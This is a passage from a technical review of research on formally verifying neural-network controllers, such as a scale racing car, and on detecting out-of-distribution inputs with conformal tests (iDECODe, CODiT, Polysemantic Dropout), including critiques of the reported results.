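Ivanov moved to Rensselaer in January 2022, and his group there has applied the idea behind Verisig to controllers that are not neural networks. These controllers search for the sequence of commands predicted to minimize an objective function. They use a fixed number of gradient descent steps, so they may not reach the best answer. Le, McCandless and colleagues (2026), in *Verification of Autonomous Systems with Optimal Controllers*, treat each of those steps as a step of a digital system joined to the physical one. They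 verified that models of a drone and of a cart balancing a pole both end up close to their targets from a range of starting states. The method can involve very large formulas. For the cart, the formula for one component of the gradient has more than 31,000 terms in its numerator.

### The racing car

The early proofs concerned systems that existed only as equations. To compare a proof with real driving, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019), in *Case Study*, trained networks to steer a one-tenth-scale racing car through hallways. Ivanov had won a competition for these cars in 2016. Each network received distances from a LiDAR, a sensor that measures the distance to the nearest surface along each of many laser rays. They aimed to prove that the car would stay at least 0.3 m from the walls for seven seconds if it started anywhere within a 20 cm range in the middle of the hallway.

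The LiDAR has 1,081 rays, but Verisig could handle only about 40. The group divided the starting range into 100 parts. For one network with 41 rays, Verisig verified most of the range, but two parts were unfinished after 24 hours. It could not finish any network with 61 rays. Analyzing the network took only about 10% of the running time. Most of the rest was spent analyzing the car and its LiDAR, because a ray may hit different walls depending on where the car is, and Verisig has to follow each possibility separately.

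The group then drove the real car with 12 networks that used 21 rays. They ran each network ten times with most of the reflective surfaces covered and ten times with the hallway as it was. A reflected ray makes it look as if there is no obstacle in that direction. The table groups the results by training algorithm, DDPG or TD3, and by whether Verisig had verified the networks.

| Networks | Verified? | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, uncovered |
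|---|---|---|---|
| Five trained with TD3 | Yes | 46 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| One trained with TD3 | No, the tool crashed | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Two trained with DDPG | Yes | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Four trained with DDPG | No | 36 of 40 | 20 of 40 |

When the surfaces were covered, 91% of the runs with verified networks were safe, compared with 90% of the runs with unverified ones. Ivanov and colleagues conclude that verification was strongly correlated with safe behaviour in that setting, but their counts support only the weaker claim that the model of the hallway was accurate. They provide little evidence about whether a proof made a network any safer. In the uncovered hallway, one of the verified networks crashed in all ten runs. The training algorithm was a much better predictor of safety there than verification, with 54 safe runs out of 60 for TD3 and 22 out of 60 for DDPG.

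For the two verified DDPG networks, Verisig had to divide the starting range into pieces 0.2 cm wide, compared with 0.5 cm for the TD3 networks. Ivanov and colleagues interpret the need for smaller pieces as a sign that a network is sensitive to small changes in its inputs. They also reproduced the crashes in simulation by deleting five rays near the turn, but could not train a network that coped with such faults.

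### When the model is wrong

The proofs covered a hallway without reflections, but the real hallway had them. Such mismatches between model and reality are the main objection to the approach, and they are more serious for cameras. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) explain in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* why cameras and other complex sensors are hard to model. Simple geometric models leave out effects such as reflections. Neural networks that generate realistic images capture more, but they are hard to verify in a closed loop, and it is unclear how well they represent the real world.

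One reply is to check the proof's assumptions while the machine runs, which extends the Lee group's long-standing work on run-time verification. Ivan Ruchkin, Matthew Cleaveland, Ivanov, Lee and others did this in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (2021, presented at a conference in 2022). They first prove safety under a list of assumptions. They then build a monitor for each assumption that outputs a confidence between 0 and 1 that the assumption holds, and calibrate it so that its confidence matches how often the assumption is true. Finally, a formula combines the confidences into one. For example, if safety requires two independent assumptions and their monitors output 0.9 and 0.8, multiplying them gives a combined confidence of 0.72.

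The paper proves that if each monitor's calibration error is bounded, a suitable formula can estimate the chance of safety with an error that is also bounded. The bound must allow for inaccuracies in the model and for assumptions stricter than safety requires. With such a warning, the racing car's operators could have learned that reflections had invalidated the proof, but the warning would not have steered the car away from the wall.

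### Statistical bounds inside the proof

Another reply is to measure the errors of the perception system and build them into the proof. Ivanov's and Ruchkin's groups introduced their version in *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2025), and Geng and colleagues extended it later that year. They do not model the camera at all. They assume only that the perception network reports some useful quantity, such as the car's position, with an error:

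y_k = g(x_k) + v_k

Here x_k is the true state at step k, g(x_k) is the quantity the network should report, and v_k is the network's error. Conformal prediction uses recorded examples to set a limit that the error stays below at a chosen rate. Reachability analysis then accounts for every error up to that limit.

The error must stay within its limit at every step of a run. The simplest way to ensure this is to divide the permitted failure rate among the steps, so a 5% failure rate over 50 steps leaves only 0.1% for each. These limits are so wide that the reachable set soon becomes useless. Cleaveland had earlier tightened them by weighting the time steps differently. Geng and colleagues argue that the error often depends more on the machine's state than on the time. For example, a camera image may blur at high speed, and a LiDAR ray may reflect only at certain angles. They therefore divide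 the states into regions, each with its own limit, and use a search algorithm to choose the regions that give the tightest results.

When a machine's state is uncertain, it could be in any of several regions, so the analysis splits into many branches. Geng and colleagues merge similar branches, which shortens the calculation but makes the reachable set slightly larger. They tested the method on a Mountain Car that perceives its state through images and on a one-tenth-scale racing car with LiDAR. In both cases, the reachable sets were much smaller than those computed with time-based limits. The racing car used a conventional controller, so its only neural network was for perception.

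This guarantee is weaker than Verisig's, because it holds only with high probability over randomly drawn starting states. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), a survey that Pappas co-wrote, describes this kind of statistical verification as an efficient alternative to checking every possible behaviour. As with prediction sets, the failures could all come from one small part of the range of starting states, like the interval Verisig identified on Mountain Car. Distribution shift is also a problem, since data from a hallway with covered surfaces would not give a valid limit for an uncovered one.

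Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, including Lee, Sokolsky and Ruchkin, calculate a probability of safety instead of a reachable set in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025). Their example is a car that brakes automatically when its camera detects an obstacle. They divide the possible situations into a finite number of states and use labelled data to estimate how likely the detector is to find the obstacle in each. Each estimate is an interval because the data are limited. A program called a model checker then finds the lowest probability of safety consistent with all the intervals.

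Grouping situations together also hides differences within each group. If the detector detects an obstacle 95% of the time at 20 metres and 85% of the time at 25, a single average for that range is too optimistic at the far end. Cleaveland and colleagues use a statistical model to estimate how detection varies within each group, and widen the intervals to account for it. They prove that, with high probability, the result does not overstate the car's safety. In tests with YOLO11, a widely used object detector, simpler methods overstated safety but theirs did not. The images came from the driving simulator CARLA, so a bound for a real road would require labelled images from that road.

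## Ramneet Kaur and the detection of unfamiliar inputs

Prediction sets lose their guarantee when the data change, and a safety proof may not hold when the world differs from the model used in the proof. A machine that could detect such situations could slow down, stop or hand over to a person. Ramneet Kaur worked on one part of this problem, out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, which is deciding whether an input is unlikely under the distribution of the training data. Kaur's thesis distinguishes unknown classes, such as a fox shown to a network trained only on cats and dogs, from covariate shifts, such as foggy images shown to a network trained only on images from clear days.

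### Confidence, attacks and shifting streams

A network can be confident about an unfamiliar input. Yucen Lily Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, point out that a network trained to separate cats from dogs may be confident about an airplane if the airplane has a feature that distinguishes the two animals. The network may also be undecided about an ordinary photograph of a cat next to a dog.

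Adversarial examples are inputs that an attacker has altered, often imperceptibly, to cause a mistake. They are not necessarily OOD. If the training set had included a few images altered in the same way, other such images would be rare but still within the training distribution.

A stream of data can also shift when no single input is strange, as with the car that drives only at night. In *Sequential Covariate Shift Detection Using Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, Jang, Park and colleagues (2022) detect such shifts by training a second network to tell recent inputs from training inputs. If nothing has changed, the two kinds are indistinguishable, and the network is right half the time on average. At each step the network classifies one new input and one randomly chosen training input before it trains on them, so its record gives a fair estimate of its accuracy without setting data aside for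 testing. The method raises an alarm when a confidence interval for the accuracy excludes one half. With 100 recent inputs, 100 training inputs and a 5% significance level, 115 correct answers out of 200 are enough to raise the alarm.

The 5% limit applies to each step separately, so a long stream will produce some false alarms even if nothing changes. Jang and colleagues accepted this because they could not guarantee detecting a late shift with a single limit for all steps.

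### The conformal test

Kaur's best-known detectors judge one image or one short recording at a time, using conformal anomaly detection. Rikard Laxhammar and Göran Falkman developed this test in 2011 from conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and Glenn Shafer set out in a 2005 book. In 2015, Laxhammar and Falkman published a faster version that computes the calibration scores once, in advance. *iDECODe* (Kaur, Jha and colleagues, 2022) builds on that version.

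The test needs a nonconformity score, a number that is higher for stranger inputs. The engineer computes it for n calibration examples. A new input then receives the p-value

p = (number of calibration scores at least as high + 1) / (n + 1)

and the detector flags the input if p is below a chosen level ε. With 99 calibration scores, two of them at least as high as the new one, p is 3/100 = 0.03, so the detector flags the input at the 0.05 level.

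If the new input comes from the same distribution as the calibration examples, its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 100 scores. It has a 4% chance of being among the top four, the only places that give a p-value below 0.05. This argument works for any score, good or bad, though ties need a small correction. Like the marginal guarantee of ordinary conformal prediction, the resulting guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets. An engineer who reuses one calibration set for every input may therefore see a false alarm rate somewhat above ε.

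### iDECODe and rotated images

The score in iDECODe relies on equivariance. A function f is equivariant if transforming its input changes its output in a predictable way:

f(g(x)) = g′(f(x))

Here g is a transformation such as a rotation, and g′ is the corresponding change in the output. A network that learns this behaviour from examples may not show it on data unlike those examples. For images, Kaur and colleagues train a network to estimate the rotation or distortion applied, and they use the error of that estimate as the score.

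Other researchers had used such errors to detect unfamiliar images since 2018. iDECODe added the conformal guarantee and a way to combine several transformations. An unfamiliar image may behave like a familiar one under one rotation, but it is less likely to do so under five. The method therefore draws five random transformations for each image, adds up the errors, and compares the sum with those computed the same way for the calibration images. Each image together with its own random transformations is still an independent draw from one distribution, so the ranking argument also applies to the sums.

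A common test uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The network trains on one class, and the other nine count as unfamiliar. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a random unfamiliar input is scored as more unusual than a random ordinary one, so guessing gives 50%. iDECODe averaged 91.2%, compared with 90.1% for an earlier detector based on rotations and shifts and 90.0% for another called CSI. On CIFAR-100, which has 20 groups of classes, CSI did better, with 89.6% to iDECODe's 80.7%. Kaur and colleagues reply that CSI trains on altered images as stand-ins for unfamiliar ones and offers no guarantee. On audio clips iDECODe averaged 60.1%, the best result in the comparison but not far above guessing.

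It also detected adversarial images, with an AUROC of at least 95% on four kinds of attack, although two detectors trained on one of those attacks outperformed it on that attack.

### CODiT and time series

When a camera gets stuck and repeats one frame, each frame looks normal and only the sequence is wrong. *CODiT* (Kaur, Sridhar and colleagues, 2022; presented at a conference in 2023) adapted the idea to such cases. Its network receives 16 consecutive frames that have been sped up to double speed, shuffled, reversed, reversed in the second half only, or left unchanged. The network has to identify which of these five treatments was applied, and its error is again the score.

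CODiT repeats the test on the same window with several randomly chosen treatments, each time with a different calibration set, and combines the p-values by Fisher's method. With t as the product of n p-values, the combined value is

t × Σ_{i=0}^{n−1} (−ln t)ⁱ / i!

Three p-values of 0.10 give t = 0.001 and a combined value of 0.032, which would trigger an alarm at the 0.05 level even though none of the three would alone.

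Fisher's method requires independent p-values. Neighbouring windows from one drive resemble each other, so each calibration set contains only one window per drive. In their proof, Kaur and colleagues infer independence from the random choice of treatments and calibration windows. This is doubtful because all the p-values concern the same window, and an ordinary window that is odd in some general way could score high under every treatment. If three p-values were always equal, the combined test would flag about 12% of ordinary windows instead of the intended 5%. The calibration sets also overlap, since all 20 in the main experiment were drawn from the same 13 drives. In their tests the average false alarm rate stayed close to the chosen level, so the dependence may be mild in practice.

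For that experiment, the researchers trained the network on clear days in the CARLA simulator, then added bad weather or darkness to the test drives. The table gives the AUROC of CODiT and three earlier detectors. Two of the earlier detectors examine frames one by one, and the third analyses the apparent motion between frames.

| Condition | Cai and Koutsoukos (single frames) | Ramakrishna and colleagues (single frames) | Feng and colleagues (motion) | CODiT |
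|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 52.0% | 41.0% | 86.1% | 99.7% |
| Snow | 53.2% | 97.5% | 95.9% | 96.7% |
| Night | 50.9% | 95.6% | 75.1% | 98.9% |

CODiT also works on data other than video. Using records of healthy people's walking as the ordinary data, it detected patients with one of three neurological diseases with an AUROC of 86.7%, compared with 76.2% for a simpler baseline. The healthy group had only 16 people, five of whom were in the test.

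Later detectors also have high reported scores, but on other data. *AP-OOD* (2026), for instance, averages 96.4% on text summarisation, which is weak evidence of how it would compare with iDECODe on images. Benchmarks can also be faulty. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) reports that the supposedly unfamiliar images in one benchmark included a class from the training data, and that correcting this raised the AUROC from 32.6% to 91.1%.

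### Foxes, crabs and gulls

A transformation can affect images of an unknown class just as it affects images of known ones. A network that has learned to recognize rotation in pictures of dogs, for example, may recognize it equally well in pictures of foxes. When Kaur and colleagues trained on all ten CIFAR-10 classes and set the detector to accept 90% of ordinary images, it caught only 48.7% of images from CIFAR-100, whose classes are different. If 1% of a car's inputs were unfamiliar in this way, 10,000 inputs would produce about 990 false alarms and 49 correct ones. A much simpler detector, which uses only a classifier's highest confidence, caught 50.5%.

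Rotation is also of little use for objects with no natural upright position. In the tests on single groups from CIFAR-100, iDECODe's AUROC ranged from 59.9% to 98.3%. By the dataset's standard numbering, the lowest score was for invertebrates such as crabs and snails, and the highest was for trees.

Irrelevant backgrounds cause the opposite problem. Suppose every gull in the training photographs is over water. A gull in a car park is then unlikely under the training distribution, so flagging it is correct by the standard of the conformal test. The alarm is useful if the classifier relies on the water, because it will then probably misclassify the gull, but if the classifier relies on the bird, the alarm only suppresses a correct answer. Kaur's thesis therefore proposes that screening for unknown classes should account for how robust the classifier is to such spurious features.

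Kaur, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Using Semantic Information for Defining and Detecting OOD Inputs*, found that existing detectors fit the training data too closely. The detectors flagged familiar classes when the pictures came from another dataset and missed classes absent from training. The researchers propose estimating the distribution the engineer intended, using a segmentation network, which divides an image into meaningful parts. This improved detection by 57% on a set of bird images and by 46% on CelebA, a collection of faces. The drawback is that someone has to decide which parts of an image matter.

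Xiayan Ji, a co-author of that paper, wrote a 2025 thesis that combines anomaly detection with explanations and feedback. Explanations could be especially useful when the background triggers an alarm, since a person who knows that the car park was the cause can ignore the alarm.

### Missed inputs

The guarantee limits false alarms but not misses. A detector that flagged 5% of its inputs at random would satisfy a 5% bound while missing 95% of the unfamiliar ones. The conformal test also does not make a score better at detection. In iDECODe's comparison with CIFAR-100, the AUROC for a single transformation was 72.61% with raw scores and 72.60% with p-values.

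Nobody can bound how many unfamiliar inputs a detector misses without assuming something about those inputs, because they might look exactly like familiar ones. Jang and colleagues have a bound for streams, provided that their second network distinguishes the shifted inputs from the training data with an accuracy above one half by some margin.

### Whether detectors answer the right question

Li and colleagues raise a more fundamental objection, arguing that a network trained only on familiar classes cannot be expected to recognise unfamiliar ones. Some detectors measure whether the network is unsure which familiar label to give, and others measure whether its internal features are far from those of the training data. Neither directly tests whether the input comes from a different distribution.

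To illustrate this, they trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then used its features to detect dogs as unfamiliar. The AUROC was 53.7%, hardly better than guessing, because nothing in the training had required the network to tell a dog from a cat. They also estimated how well any method could do with a given network's features by training a classifier on both familiar and unfamiliar examples. Even with the largest network they tried, trained on internet-scale data, this classifier's AUROC was more than five percentage points below 100% on a hard set of images.

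This criticism applies directly to some of Kaur's work. A 2021 detector by Kaur and others combined confidence scores with distances between features, and the audio version of iDECODe compares a classifier's labels before and after a transformation. The networks in the image version and in CODiT learn to identify transformations instead of classes, so they do not have the particular blind spot of a cat and dog classifier.

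Still, a similar objection applies to them. Their scores measure how well a network can identify a rotation or a reversal. The method depends on the network failing at this on unfamiliar inputs, but nothing in the training makes it fail. A network that learned rotation well enough to handle every kind of photograph would be useless as a detector. Li and colleagues report a comparable effect in a statistical model of image features, where fitting the familiar data less closely steadily improved detection. The CIFAR-100 result is what one would expect if the objection holds for rotation too. The objection does not affect the bound on false alarms.

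### From unfamiliar to unsafe

Kaur joined SRI, a research institute in California, in January 2024, according to Kaur's home page. Two SRI researchers, Susmit Jha and Anirban Roy, had already worked on both iDECODe and CODiT.

The group next questioned whether detecting unfamiliar inputs is the right goal for a machine that has to stay safe. In *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), including Kaur and Insup Lee, simulated a cart balancing a pole. When they changed the pole's mass, the controller on average still kept the pole upright, although the motion was often very unlike the training data, so an out-of-distribution detector would have raised needless alarms.

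Their monitor predicts danger directly. A network forecasts the machine's next five states, and the monitor computes by how much the machine will keep its required distance from obstacles. It raises an alarm if this predicted clearance is smaller than a safety margin. Adaptive conformal prediction, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2021, keeps adjusting the margin:

δ_{t+1} = δ_t + γ(δ − e_t)

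Here δ is the permitted error rate, and e_t is 1 if the last forecast was too optimistic by more than the margin, and 0 otherwise. A lower δ_t means a wider margin. The paper sets δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, so each error lowers δ_t by 0.0045 and each success raises it by 0.0005.

Over time the error rate approaches 10%, no matter how the data change. But after T steps the theorem still allows an error rate of up to 0.1 + 21/T. For a run of 200 steps, the longest in the racing car experiment, that is 20.5%. The errors can also cluster. Lin and colleagues observed sudden drops in performance at difficult places such as sharp corners, where errors are most dangerous.

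The experiment used a simulated version of Ivanov's racing car with five LiDAR rays missing, the fault that had reproduced the real car's crashes. The monitor warned of 94% of safety violations, compared with 56% for ordinary conformal prediction and 45% for a variant designed to withstand limited shifts. Adaptive conformal prediction alone also reached 56%, so the improvement came from retraining the forecasting network on situations where it had made large errors. However, 24% of the monitor's alarms were false, compared with 15% for ordinary conformal prediction. The monitor also assumes exact knowledge of the car's position and of every obstacle, which a real car with a failing LiDAR might not have.

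### Language models outside their speciality

Kaur's work at SRI also includes a 2024 workshop paper on uncertainty in language models' answers and a 2025 paper with Trilok Padhi on language models that handle images as well as text. In *Polysemantic Dropout*, Gupta, Kaur and colleagues (2025) returned to the conformal test. They studied two medical models, EYE-LLaMA for eye diseases and MentaLLaMA for mental health, which often give wrong answers to questions outside their field.

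The score depends on how many of the most active neurons in a layer can be switched off before the answer changes. The method switches them off five at a time, up to about 30, until another language model classifies the answer as changed. Gupta and colleagues expected answers within the model's field to stay the same with more neurons switched off. They repeat the test in three layers and merge the p-values by doubling their average. This rule, from Vovk and Ruodu Wang, is valid even if the p-values depend on each other, so it avoids the weakness in CODiT's proof. It is also more conservative than Fisher's method. Values of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04 merge to 0.06, which is not an alarm at the 0.05 level, while Fisher's method would give about 0.002.

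The AUROC for EYE-LLaMA was 83% on questions about COVID-19 and 91% on general medical exam questions. For MentaLLaMA, it was 95% and 96%. The false alarm rate stayed within the bound for EYE-LLaMA but exceeded it for MentaLLaMA at some of the higher thresholds, which Gupta and colleagues attribute to the limited calibration data.

With EYE-LLaMA's best single layer, raw scores gave an AUROC of 53% on the paper's COVID-19 questions, and p-values gave 77%. This gap is puzzling because converting scores to p-values preserves their order, apart from ties, so it should hardly matter, as in iDECODe. The method's treatment of answers that never change may explain the gap. When no answer changes in any layer, as happened for 3% of EYE-LLaMA's questions, the method assumes that the question is within the model's field.

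Gupta and colleagues found that answers to multiple-choice questions change more easily than free-text answers, and the medical exam set is entirely multiple-choice. Some of the 91% may therefore reflect the format of the questions rather than their subject, much as an image detector may react to a background.
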